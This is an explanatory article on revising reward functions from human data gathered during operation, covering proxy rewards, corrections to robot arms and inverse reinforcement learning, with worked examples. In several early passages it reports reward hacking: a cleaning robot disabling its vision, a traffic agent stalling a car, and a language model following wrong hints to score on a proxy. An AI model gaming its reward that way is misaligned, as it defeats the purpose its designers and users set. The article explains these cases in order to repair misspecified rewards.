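# Revising Reward Functions with Human Data Collected During Operation

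## What does it mean to revise a reward function, and why do it during operation?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. Engineers write this rule by hand or fit it to examples of human behaviour, but they finish it before they know every situation the system will meet. Revising a reward function means changing the rule after the system's behaviour has exposed a fault in it. Much of the evidence for such a change comes from ordinary use. When people push a robot arm aside, take the wheel from a self-driving car or delete a draft that a language model wrote, they reveal something about what they wanted instead.

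### States, actions and reward

At each step the system observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action, such as braking. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The total reward is the sum of the scores along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer only has to be able to rate solutions, not know how to solve the task. However, the designer's control is indirect, because a change to the score alters behaviour only through the search for a high total.

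Many reward functions are weighted sums. The designer chooses features, φ₁ to φₖ, which are measured quantities such as speed, and gives each one a weight:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this form for highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights. With a reward of this form, a policy's expected total reward depends only on the expected totals of its features, so two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward, even if their other effects on the world differ.

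A hospital delivery robot might earn its speed in metres per second as points each second and lose 100 points for a collision. Suppose a cleaner has just mopped three metres of corridor. If the robot holds 1.5 m/s for the next 20 seconds, it earns 30 points. If it crosses the wet stretch at 0.5 m/s, which takes six seconds, and drives at full speed for the other 14, it earns 24. Neither option involves a collision, so the robot crosses at full speed, and its wheels carry water down the corridor, where people can slip. At the next wet patch, an operator takes over and drives across slowly. The robot's training worked as intended, but its reward function has no feature that measures wet floors because the designers never considered them.

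### The reward on paper and the result people want

The designers' formula is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the hospital wants, which nobody has written down in full. Suppose a fuller version would also subtract 5 points for every second of fast driving on a wet floor. The fast crossing spends two seconds on the wet floor, so it drops to 20 points, while the slow one stays at 24. Any penalty above 3 points per second would make the slow crossing score higher. Similarly, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a proxy as misspecified if the best policy for the proxy earns less of the true reward than the best policy for the true reward does, so an error that never changes the best policy does not count as misspecification.

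*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two ways in which a wrong objective does damage. A side effect is a harmful change that the reward ignores, as when a robot knocks over a vase on its shortest path. Designers can penalise broken vases, but they cannot list every disruption in advance. Reward hacking means scoring high in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The water in the corridor is a side effect. The delivery robot could also hack its reward, because the formula gives points for speed, not arrival. At 1.5 m/s, it earns 30 points every 20 seconds whether it circles an empty storeroom or carries medicine to a ward.

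Definitions of reward hacking vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as any state and action where the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward. A proxy can meet this definition without doing harm if the policy never takes that action in that state. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) deliberately builds a gap between the two rewards into a language-model test. Some multiple-choice questions come with a hint, and the proxy gives 1 point for the hinted answer while the true reward gives 1 point for the correct answer. A model that follows a wrong hint therefore scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

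A proxy can track the true reward well and still fail under training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four the drop was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was a short commute. Small neural networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the stopped car's passengers stuck. The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a high correlation before training is weak evidence that a proxy will work.

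Pan and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Misweighting gives the right features the wrong weights. An ontological error measures the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commute time, and they also count omitting the political cost of lockdowns as this type. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area. The wet floor is an omission like the political cost, so no adjustment of the weights on speed and collisions will make the robot slow down for water and move fast everywhere else.

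There is a theoretical reason not to rely on proxy rewards that are nearly right. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on a sufficiently large set of policies, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent, a result restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). On a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there are unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward. The theorem does not establish how often training will find a harmful change of policy.

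### Why the evidence comes late

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. Roy notes that a system exploring a large environment will reach situations they did not foresee, where the same reward can become counterproductive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual remedy as training the system, watching it, editing the reward function by hand and training again. As training changes the policy, the system visits different states, so data collected before training can miss faults that training brings out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an example. In one test, a program that knew the true reward compared pairs of short clips in place of human judges. When the researchers fitted a reward only to comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid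 losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the system learns.

*Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that a system that receives a reward signal after deployment should keep learning from it rather than wait for people to decide when to update the policy. This works if the signal is sound, but the delivery robot could keep learning from its speed and collision score for years and only get better at crossing wet floors fast. Correcting that kind of fault requires using the human data to change the score itself.

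### Three possible repairs

After the takeover, the hospital's engineers could revise the reward by adding a wet-floor feature with a negative weight. They could train the policy to copy what the operator did. Or they could leave the reward and the policy unchanged and add a fixed rule, such as a speed limit of 0.5 m/s on wet floors.

A fixed rule is easy to check, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) suggest in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that designers of safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars may need to impose constraints that learning from users cannot override. But a fixed rule makes no trade-offs, so the robot would keep to 0.5 m/s even when a delivery was urgent and the corridor was empty, unless someone had written an exception for that case.

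Copying the operator's actions requires no theory of why the operator slowed down, but without one, a system can fail in unfamiliar states. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* that a network trained on recorded driving has no influence on the states in its training data, but on the road its own actions determine what it meets next. A small error leads to an unfamiliar state, where further errors are more likely. A reward function still ranks the options in a state that no recording contains. Abbeel and Ng called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" and tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Inferring the reward from an expert's trajectories approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than repeating the expert's action wherever one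 was recorded, though their algorithm had the advantage of knowing the relevant features.

In newer work on robot arms, *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The method infers a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, from a few operator takeovers and uses it to choose among movements that the unchanged network proposes. On a simulated coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success in held-out scenes after eight corrections, while fine-tuning the network on the operators' actions reached 28% with about three times as many corrections. On real arms, it averaged 61.0% progress through the tasks, against 35.1% for the next-best method.

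These figures favour inferred costs, but the two methods did not use the same information. Operators described each correction in words, which the copying method did not use, and in simulation the cost-based method could predict the results of a movement with the simulator's physics. A revised reward also works in a new building only as well as its features do. If the robot's sensors cannot tell water from polished linoleum there, the new weight will slow the robot down in the wrong places.

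Some ways of dealing with a flawed reward function use no new data on what people want. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains one policy against a set of plausible proxy reward functions. This limits the damage from a wrong reward function but doesn't identify the right one.

### What people's actions can reveal

Jeon and colleagues treat each kind of human behaviour as a choice among options, many of them implicit. Someone who turns a robot off, for instance, chooses the trajectory in which it stops over the one in which it carries on. Their scheme covers demonstrations, corrections, switching off, and reward and punishment. It extends naturally to takeovers and to people's choices to keep or discard output.

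| Operation data | Example | Implied comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The operator drives a whole delivery | This trajectory against all others the operator could have driven | The trade-offs along the route, and the goal |
| Correction | A nurse nudges the robot aside while it keeps driving | This push against other possible pushes | What was wrong at that point, but little about the goal |
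| Takeover | The operator grabs the controls before a wet patch | Taking control against letting the robot continue | From the timing, what the operator wanted to prevent; from the driving, what was better |
| Rating | A nurse presses "good" or "bad" after a trip | The trip against the one the nurse expected | Whether the trip met expectations, but not why |
| Kept or discarded output | A dispatcher accepts or rejects a proposed route | Using the output against doing without it | Whether the whole was good enough, but not which part failed |

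The row on ratings is based on studies, cited by Jeon and colleagues, in which people rewarded and punished relative to what they expected. A robot that treats "good" as a fixed number of points will misread a nurse who has come to expect very little of it. Inaction also counts as a choice in this scheme, so an hour without a takeover is mild evidence that the robot drove acceptably, provided somebody was watching. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of data early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons between trajectories became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

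### How reliably people choose

To get from a choice to a reward, a system needs a model of how people choose. The usual one gives option c, out of a set C, the probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), with the sum over every option c′ in C

where r is the reward the person has in mind and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people pick an option which is, on average, within some margin of the best, and otherwise assuming as little as possible. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

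Suppose the operator has the fuller reward in mind, so that the slow crossing is worth 24 and the fast one 20. The probability of choosing the slow crossing is then 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)), which is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 0.25, and 98% at β = 1. If the operator cared only about speed and collisions, the slow crossing would be worth 24 and the fast one 30, and the probability of choosing the slow one would be 18% at β = 0.25 and about 0.25% at β = 1.

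β therefore settles how much one observation should count. When the operator crosses slowly, the fuller reward explains it about 4 times as well as the original at β = 0.25, and about 400 times as well at β = 1. As β grows without limit the choice turns into a hard constraint, in this case that the wet-floor penalty must be at least 3 points per second. An engineer who sets β too high will rewrite the reward after a single slip of the hand.

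The formula has known weaknesses. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so choices alone cannot show whether a person is careful or has strong preferences. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes in obvious cases, but they sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Jeon and colleagues add that the set of options a person chose from is also a guess. For example, if an operator's joystick had only one speed, using it does not show that the operator preferred that speed.

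### The revision cycle

Revision runs in a loop. The hospital records what the robot sensed and did before the takeover, what the operator did next, and what happened after the robot regained control. An algorithm or an engineer infers a new reward from these records. A robot with a trained policy has to be retrained on the new reward, but one that plans by comparing possible trajectories as it drives can use the new weights immediately. The engineers then test the robot, including on dry floors, where its behavior should not have changed, and deploy the result. Any new takeovers provide data for the next revision.

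Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate most of this loop. They keep the designer's formula and add a learned correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refit the correction. The fitting discourages changes where the original formula already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly. Where the formula ranks a pair wrongly, the fitting favours lowering the score of the worse trajectory over raising the score of the better one, because in most known cases of reward hacking the reward function scores bad behaviour too highly. On four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, the method matched or beat every alternative within the number of preferences allowed. A computer generated those preferences from the true reward, using the exponential formula, so the experiments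 provide little evidence about how the method would work with tired or distracted operators. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

That last result is a reason to take the test step seriously. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes testing every correction with automated attacks that look for new faults, then having a human expert give final approval. Without a check like this, a revision can make the system worse. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

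## How does one human correction change the reward?

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) start from the observation that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so they treat a push as evidence about the reward weights the person has in mind. The arm replans with revised weights as it moves, so a push halfway through a task can change how it does the rest. Most robot arms do not use pushes in this way. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact with people, an arm yields when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, as if tied to that path by springs.

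In the running example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm can measure the mug's distance from the table and its tilt, but how much each matters to the person is unknown.

### From a push to new weights

A push acts on the arm at one moment, while the reward scores a whole trajectory. The method therefore begins by turning the push into the trajectory that the person seems to want:

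intended trajectory = planned trajectory + μ × A⁻¹ × U

U lists the person's force at each time step, and is zero except at the present moment, when the person pushes. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over neighbouring points, and μ sets how far the trajectory bends. The start and end of the trajectory stay where they were. Without the spreading, one point would jump to where the hand had moved it and the rest of the path would stay the same.

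The next step is to ask how probable this intended trajectory would be if the person had a particular set of weights, w. Let Φ be the list of a trajectory's feature totals, so that its total reward is the weighted sum w · Φ. Losey and colleagues use the exponential choice model with a penalty for effort, since people would rather push a little than a lot. An exact probability would require a comparison with every other trajectory the person could have wanted. They approximate that comparison from the shape of the reward near the planned trajectory, which leaves

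P(intended trajectory, given w) ≈ exp(w · ΔΦ − λ × D²)

ΔΦ is the features of the intended trajectory minus those of the planned one, D is the distance between the two trajectories, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized.

On its own, this formula would favour ever larger weights, because doubling w doubles w · ΔΦ. The method therefore also assumes that the true weights probably lie near the old ones, following a bell curve with variance α. After taking logarithms, the best new weights are the ones that maximise

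w · ΔΦ − (1/2α) × |w − old weights|²

The effort penalty has dropped out because it does not depend on w. At the maximum the slope is zero, so ΔΦ = (w − old weights)/α. Rearranging gives the update:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory)

A feature's weight goes up if the push raised the feature and down if the push lowered it. In the derivation, α, usually called the learning rate, is large when the designers have little confidence in the starting weights. The arm repeats the update at every time step while the person is pushing, so a long push produces many updates. When nobody pushes, the two trajectories are the same and the weights don't change.

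### Approximations that keep the arm responsive

In its exact form, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the robot has to infer something hidden, here the person's weights. An exact solution would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and judge each movement partly by what the next push might reveal. Solvers available at the time could not solve even a small test problem exactly within a second, which is too slow for an arm that someone is holding.

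Losey and colleagues therefore have the arm plan as if it were about to learn the true weights at the next time step. As a result, it never moves just to provoke an informative push, and it never plans for the person to do part of the work. The arm also keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability distribution over them. It plans one trajectory from start to goal, whereas an exact solution would specify an action for every state.

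To measure how much reward these shortcuts lose, they simulated a flat, two-dimensional task that was simple enough for a fuller calculation. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best trajectory. When the simulated person's pushes matched the model, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the fuller calculation. The difference is small, but the fuller calculation was also based on the assumption that the weights were about to become known, and it included only two candidate weights. The comparison therefore does not show how much reward the arm loses by never seeking information.

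### Updating every weight or only one

People can rarely change one feature of a robot arm's movement without changing others. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The update rule cannot distinguish which of these changes the person intended. The paper proposes also letting people move the objects as an alternative to moving the arm.

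Suppose the coffee arm starts with a weight of 0 on "closeness to table" and 1 on "cup upright", while the person's true weights are 0.5 and 1. The person pushes the arm down, which raises closeness to the table from 0.2 to 0.7 but accidentally tilts the cup, lowering "cup upright" from 0.6 to 0.5. With α = 1, updating both weights gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for closeness and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for uprightness. Updating only the weight whose feature changed most gives 0.5 and 1, which match the person's true weights.

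The table below gives the scores of three trajectories under each set of weights. The scores leave out path length, whose weight in the reward is fixed.

| Trajectory | Closeness | Upright | Score before the push | Score after updating both | Score after updating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned: high, fairly level | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Intended: low, slightly tilted | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
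| Low, fairly level | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Under both updates the arm prefers the third trajectory, which nobody demonstrated. An arm that adopted the intended trajectory would have copied the tilt too. The two updates lead to different behaviour when the features conflict. After updating both weights, the arm will give up 0.1 of uprightness for any gain in closeness above 0.18, whereas after updating one it requires a gain above 0.2. The difference is small after one push, but five pushes with the same slip would halve the weight on keeping the cup upright.

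Losey and colleagues call the two versions all-at-once and one-at-a-time. One-at-a-time assumes the person means to change a single feature at each moment. Ideally, the arm would calculate how changing each weight in turn would shift its best trajectory, then find the shift most like the push. That calculation is too slow, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, and the arm picks the feature that the push changed most. This choice depends on how the designers scale the features, and the arm picks the wrong feature when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the same push had lowered "cup upright" by 0.6, the arm would have cut that weight to 0.4 without learning anything about the table.

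### What happened in the experiments

Losey and colleagues first compared the two versions, one updating all the weights and the other updating only one, in a simulation. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table, but their pushes varied randomly and tended to pull it towards their own body. They had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two versions behaved identically. In this simulation, the restriction helped with the kind of error it was designed for, but real people make other errors too.

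The first study with people tested whether a robot arm should learn from pushes. Ten people worked with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person used the learning arm and an arm under impedance control, which yielded to pushes but did not learn from them. People pushed the learning arm with less force and for less time, and it moved more as they wanted. On seven-point scales, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the yielding arm, and its collaboration at 4.8 against 1.8. They did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

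The study was a favourable test in some respects. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so a clumsy push had nothing to damage, and all ten participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers also chose the desired movement and showed it to participants beforehand, which made performance measurable but removed any doubt about what the person wanted.

An arm could also outperform one that learns nothing by bending its path after each push and keeping the bend, without inferring a reward. In another simulation, Losey and colleagues compared their method with such an arm on the laptop task. The simulated person needed fewer corrections with the method that inferred weights, because each push changed the rest of the path and not just the part near the hand. The learning robot avoided the laptop without help after four corrections.

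The second study compared the two update rules using corrections from twelve people. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong, and in the other, the weight on the cup's orientation was wrong too. When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time updating ended with weights closer to the true ones. When only the table weight was wrong, one-at-a-time updating kept the cup weight closer to its true value but learned the table weight less well, probably because the rule left the table weight unchanged whenever a push happened to turn the cup more than it lowered the arm.

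In both tasks, one-at-a-time updating changed weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt less need to undo what the arm had learned. However, it did not significantly reduce how long or how hard they pushed, and it had no consistent effect on the quality of the arm's actual movement. Its advantage was mostly in the reward the arm had at the end, which matters more if the arm keeps its weights for the next task than if it starts afresh each time. Participants also knew which rule the arm was using and how it interpreted pushes, which an ordinary user might not know.

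### Linked pushes, uncertainty and overshooting

Both update rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this fails. Two arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm towards the right place squeezes or stretches the bag until the person moves the other arm. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person does not care about the groceries.

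Their method scores a series of pushes together under each candidate reward. It adds up the rewards of the trajectories after each push, giving older ones less weight, and subtracts the effort of pushing. It then compares the total with the best that a person with that reward could have achieved in the same number of pushes. The method computes these best totals beforehand, so the robots can update their estimate of the reward during the task. With nine people and three candidate rewards, it identified the right reward 82.22% of the time. Treating the pushes as independent gave 31.11%, about the same as guessing, and looking only at the final trajectory gave 53.33%. In a simpler browser task with one robot, the final trajectory did about as well as the series, because people could fix everything by the end.

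Another weakness of the basic rule is that it keeps only a best estimate of each weight and doesn't track how uncertain that estimate is. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) had already addressed this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. The filter replaces the α shared by all the weights with a gain that is larger for more uncertain weights. Suppose the coffee arm's cup weight is already well established, so its gain is 0.1, while the gain for the weight on closeness to the table is 1. The accidental tilt then lowers the cup weight from 1 to 0.99 instead of 0.9, and the closeness weight still changes by the full amount.

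The arm can also plan cautiously by using less favourable weights within its range of uncertainty. If it is unsure whether the person minds coffee passing over the table, it goes around the table. In simulations, the filter learned faster than the rule with one shared rate matched to the filter's average gain, even though the simulated pushes broke the filter's assumptions about noise. The tests included no real people.

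Updates can also be too large. A person who pushes too hard may make an arm swing from one wrong behaviour to the opposite one. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, derive a condition for an update to bring the weights closer to the true ones:

α × |g|² < 2 × (g · e)

A correction moves the weights closer to the true ones when α|g|² < 2 g · e, where g is the change the rule proposes before multiplying by α, and e is the true weights minus the current ones. The update therefore has to point roughly in the right direction and not overshoot. In the coffee example, g is (0.5, −0.1) and e is (0.5, 0), so |g|² is 0.26 and g · e is 0.25. The condition holds at α = 1, since 0.26 is less than 0.5. It fails at α = 2, since 0.52 is more than 0.5, and the weights land on 1 and 0.8, further from the truth than before the push.

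A working robot cannot check the condition because it does not know the true weights. Mehta and colleagues instead train a neural network beforehand on simulated people whose weights they know. The network adds a term to each update so that the condition holds for as many noisy pushes as possible, and a cap keeps this term no larger than the original update. Twelve people then taught a real arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the arm than they did with one-at-a-time updating, and its final movements had lower regret. The method depends on designers guessing roughly what people will want. When Mehta and colleagues trained the network on the wrong preferences in a simulated version of the arm task, the method did no better than the older rules.

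### Tests from 2025 and 2026

All of these rules assume that people push when the robot is doing badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They had 60 people supervise a seven-joint arm placing coloured shapes in matching holes, with the arm set to succeed without help in either 25% or 75% of trials. People failed to correct 11.3% of the attempts that were going to fail when the arm had the 25% success rate, compared with 2.8% when it had the 75% rate. They also corrected 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded at the 75% rate, compared with 2.0% at the 25% rate. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

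A needless push does little harm if it still guides the shape into the right hole. A missed failure is worse for any method that treats the absence of a correction as approval, but the push-based update avoids this mistake because it learns only from pushes. People also corrected the poor robot later than the good one. When the poor robot's movements were direct or made its goal obvious, only about 4% of the planned trajectory remained at the first push, compared with 14% to 16% for the good robot. A revised reward could therefore improve little of the current task. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script, so the study does not show how people adapt to a robot that improves.

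In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied a larger set of 3,585 corrections by 120 people. They found that a model using seven measures of the robot arm's motion predicted corrections better than one based only on how efficient the arm's path was. People responded to signs such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, so a reward that scores only the result may misrepresent why they pushed the arm.

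*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) also supports treating corrections as evidence rather than as movements to copy. In its experiments, a network trained to reproduce people's small adjustments to an existing robot policy's movements succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts on a tray task, 5 of 12 on a marker task and 3 of 12 on a cup task. When the corrections only limited the kinds of adjustment available, and a task reward selected among them, the robot succeeded in 12, 7 and 8 attempts. However, the reward was given in advance, so the result concerns how to use corrections once a sound reward exists.

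Unintended learning is also a problem over longer periods. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), twelve people typed corrections instead of pushing the robot arm, and the robot updated its reward after each correction. The comparison methods got worse over successive stages as they accumulated irrelevant features, while the new method, FLEX, maintained its performance. Participants watched the robot in simulation because some of the comparison methods made the real arm move erratically.

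The weighted sum may be too simple. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the 120-person experiments to learn which movements people preferred, and then tried to infer where they wanted the arm to place each shape. One version, which compared the corrected movement with the planned one point by point, had an error of 1.574 with a weighted sum of features and 0.073 with a small neural network instead, where 0 is a perfect match. The features described the arm's motion and progress, not preferences such as keeping a cup upright. The test also used recorded data, and nobody has yet used these learned values to steer an arm and checked whether people need to push it less.

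## How are rewards fitted to long recordings of human control?

A push on a robot arm is evidence about one moment of one task. Companies that build self-driving cars also have hundreds of hours of recordings in which a person drove the whole way. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings like these to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for finding such a function.

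### Matching features and keeping a margin

When reward is a weighted sum of features, policies with equal feature totals earn equal reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can therefore do about as well as a driver without knowing the driver's weights. It starts a list with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds weights of limited size under which the driver outscores every policy on the list by the widest possible margin, then trains the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the widest margin is close to zero, because some mixture of the listed policies then nearly matches the driver's feature totals.

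The weights are a by-product here, and the last set need not resemble the driver's own. Matching averages can also miss what happens in a particular situation. A driver who brakes hard at traffic lights and gently on bends can have the same average braking as one who does the reverse. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*. They instead fit the weights by reducing the distance between the planned and human trajectories in the same situation.

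Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, also compares trajectories within a situation. The recorded trajectory must score higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows as the alternative differs more from it. No weights can satisfy this requirement for an inconsistent driver. If someone overtakes a cyclist one day and waits behind the next day in an identical scene, each choice would have to score higher than the other. The method can penalize violations instead of forbidding them, but Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) still list imperfect demonstrations among its drawbacks in *Driving with Style*.

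### The maximum-entropy gradient

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a probability model that expects some inconsistency. It gives each trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(w · Φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′

Φ(τ) is again the list of the trajectory's feature totals. This is the exponential choice formula, with β absorbed into the weights. Of the many probability distributions that can reproduce a driver's average features, this one has the highest entropy, so it spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow and adds no other assumptions about the driver's habits.

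The best weights are the ones that make the recordings most probable. Averaged over the recordings, the logarithm of the probability is

L(w) = w · (observed average of Φ) − log Z(w)

The slope of the first term is the observed average itself. The slope of log Z(w) is the slope of Z(w) divided by Z(w), or Σ Φ(τ′) exp(w · Φ(τ′)) / Z(w). That is every trajectory's features multiplied by its probability and added up, which is the average that the current weights predict. Therefore

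gradient = observed average features − average features predicted by the current weights

Training adds a small multiple of the gradient to the weights, recalculates the prediction and repeats. Every local maximum of L is a global maximum, so the starting point does not matter. At a maximum the gradient is zero, so the predicted features equal the observed ones, as in feature matching. The push-based update for robot arms has the same form, but uses the features of the intended trajectory instead of the observed average, and those of the robot's planned trajectory instead of the predicted average.

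### One step by hand

Suppose a car can handle a junction in three ways, each with a score for progress and a score for discomfort. In ten recordings, the driver chooses the second way eight times and the first way twice.

| Option | Progress | Discomfort | Chosen | Predicted after one step | Predicted at weights (10, −7.3) | Predicted at weights (20, −12.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: fast | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 20.1% |
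| Second: steady | 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% | 33.7% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Third: slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0% | 32.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

The observed average progress is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.76, and the observed average discomfort is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With both weights at zero, the model gives each option a probability of one third, so its predicted averages are 0.67 and 0.37. The gradient is the observed averages minus the predicted ones, about (+0.09, −0.05), so the update makes the weight on progress positive and the weight on discomfort negative.

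If the step size is 1, these numbers are the new weights. The fast and steady options now tie at 0.056, and the slow one scores 0.023. The next gradient is about (+0.089, −0.050), and that update puts the steady option ahead.

The weights in this example grow without limit because the driver never took the slow option, and the formula gives an option zero probability only if its score is infinitely lower than the others. Each increase brings the predictions a little closer to 80%, 20% and 0%. Ten recordings are weak evidence that a driver would never go slowly, so engineers usually penalize large weights or stop the fitting early.

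Steering and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list every trajectory on a real road to calculate Z(w). Routes on a road map are simpler because each is a series of turns at junctions. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers to predict the next turn, the rest of the route and the destination. For steering and speed, most driving systems compare the human's trajectory with a limited set of candidates, so the fitted weights depend partly on which candidates the engineers generated.

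Chance also complicates the fit, because a driver who arrives early may have been lucky with the traffic lights. Maximum causal entropy, a later version, makes each choice depend only on what has happened so far, so the model does not assume the driver knew in advance when the lights would change. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation.

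### Keeping several rewards in play

Gradient steps produce a single set of weights. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, instead keeps a posterior over rewards. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the recorded choices under that reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Two candidates for the junction are a cautious reward with weights (5, −10) and a hurried one with weights (5, −3), each with a prior of 50%. The steady option has a probability of 72.5% under the cautious reward and 52.0% under the hurried one. After eight steady choices, the cautious reward has a posterior of 93%. But the fast option has a probability of only 0.8% under the cautious reward, compared with 38.5% under the hurried one, so the two fast choices cut the cautious reward's posterior to 0.6%.

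That reversal depends on treating both fast choices as deliberate. If the model allows a 10% chance that the driver picks at random, the cautious reward ends with a probability of 12%. The Bayesian version shows this remaining uncertainty, which helps engineers decide whether to collect more data. It also takes a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir judge each action by its long-run value under the best policy, so they have to solve the planning problem again for every new candidate reward.

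### Why recordings leave the reward open

More data of the same kind may not identify the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Although other ambiguities remain, the exponential model rules out this reward for the junction, because zero weights predict an even split and the driver clearly favoured one option.

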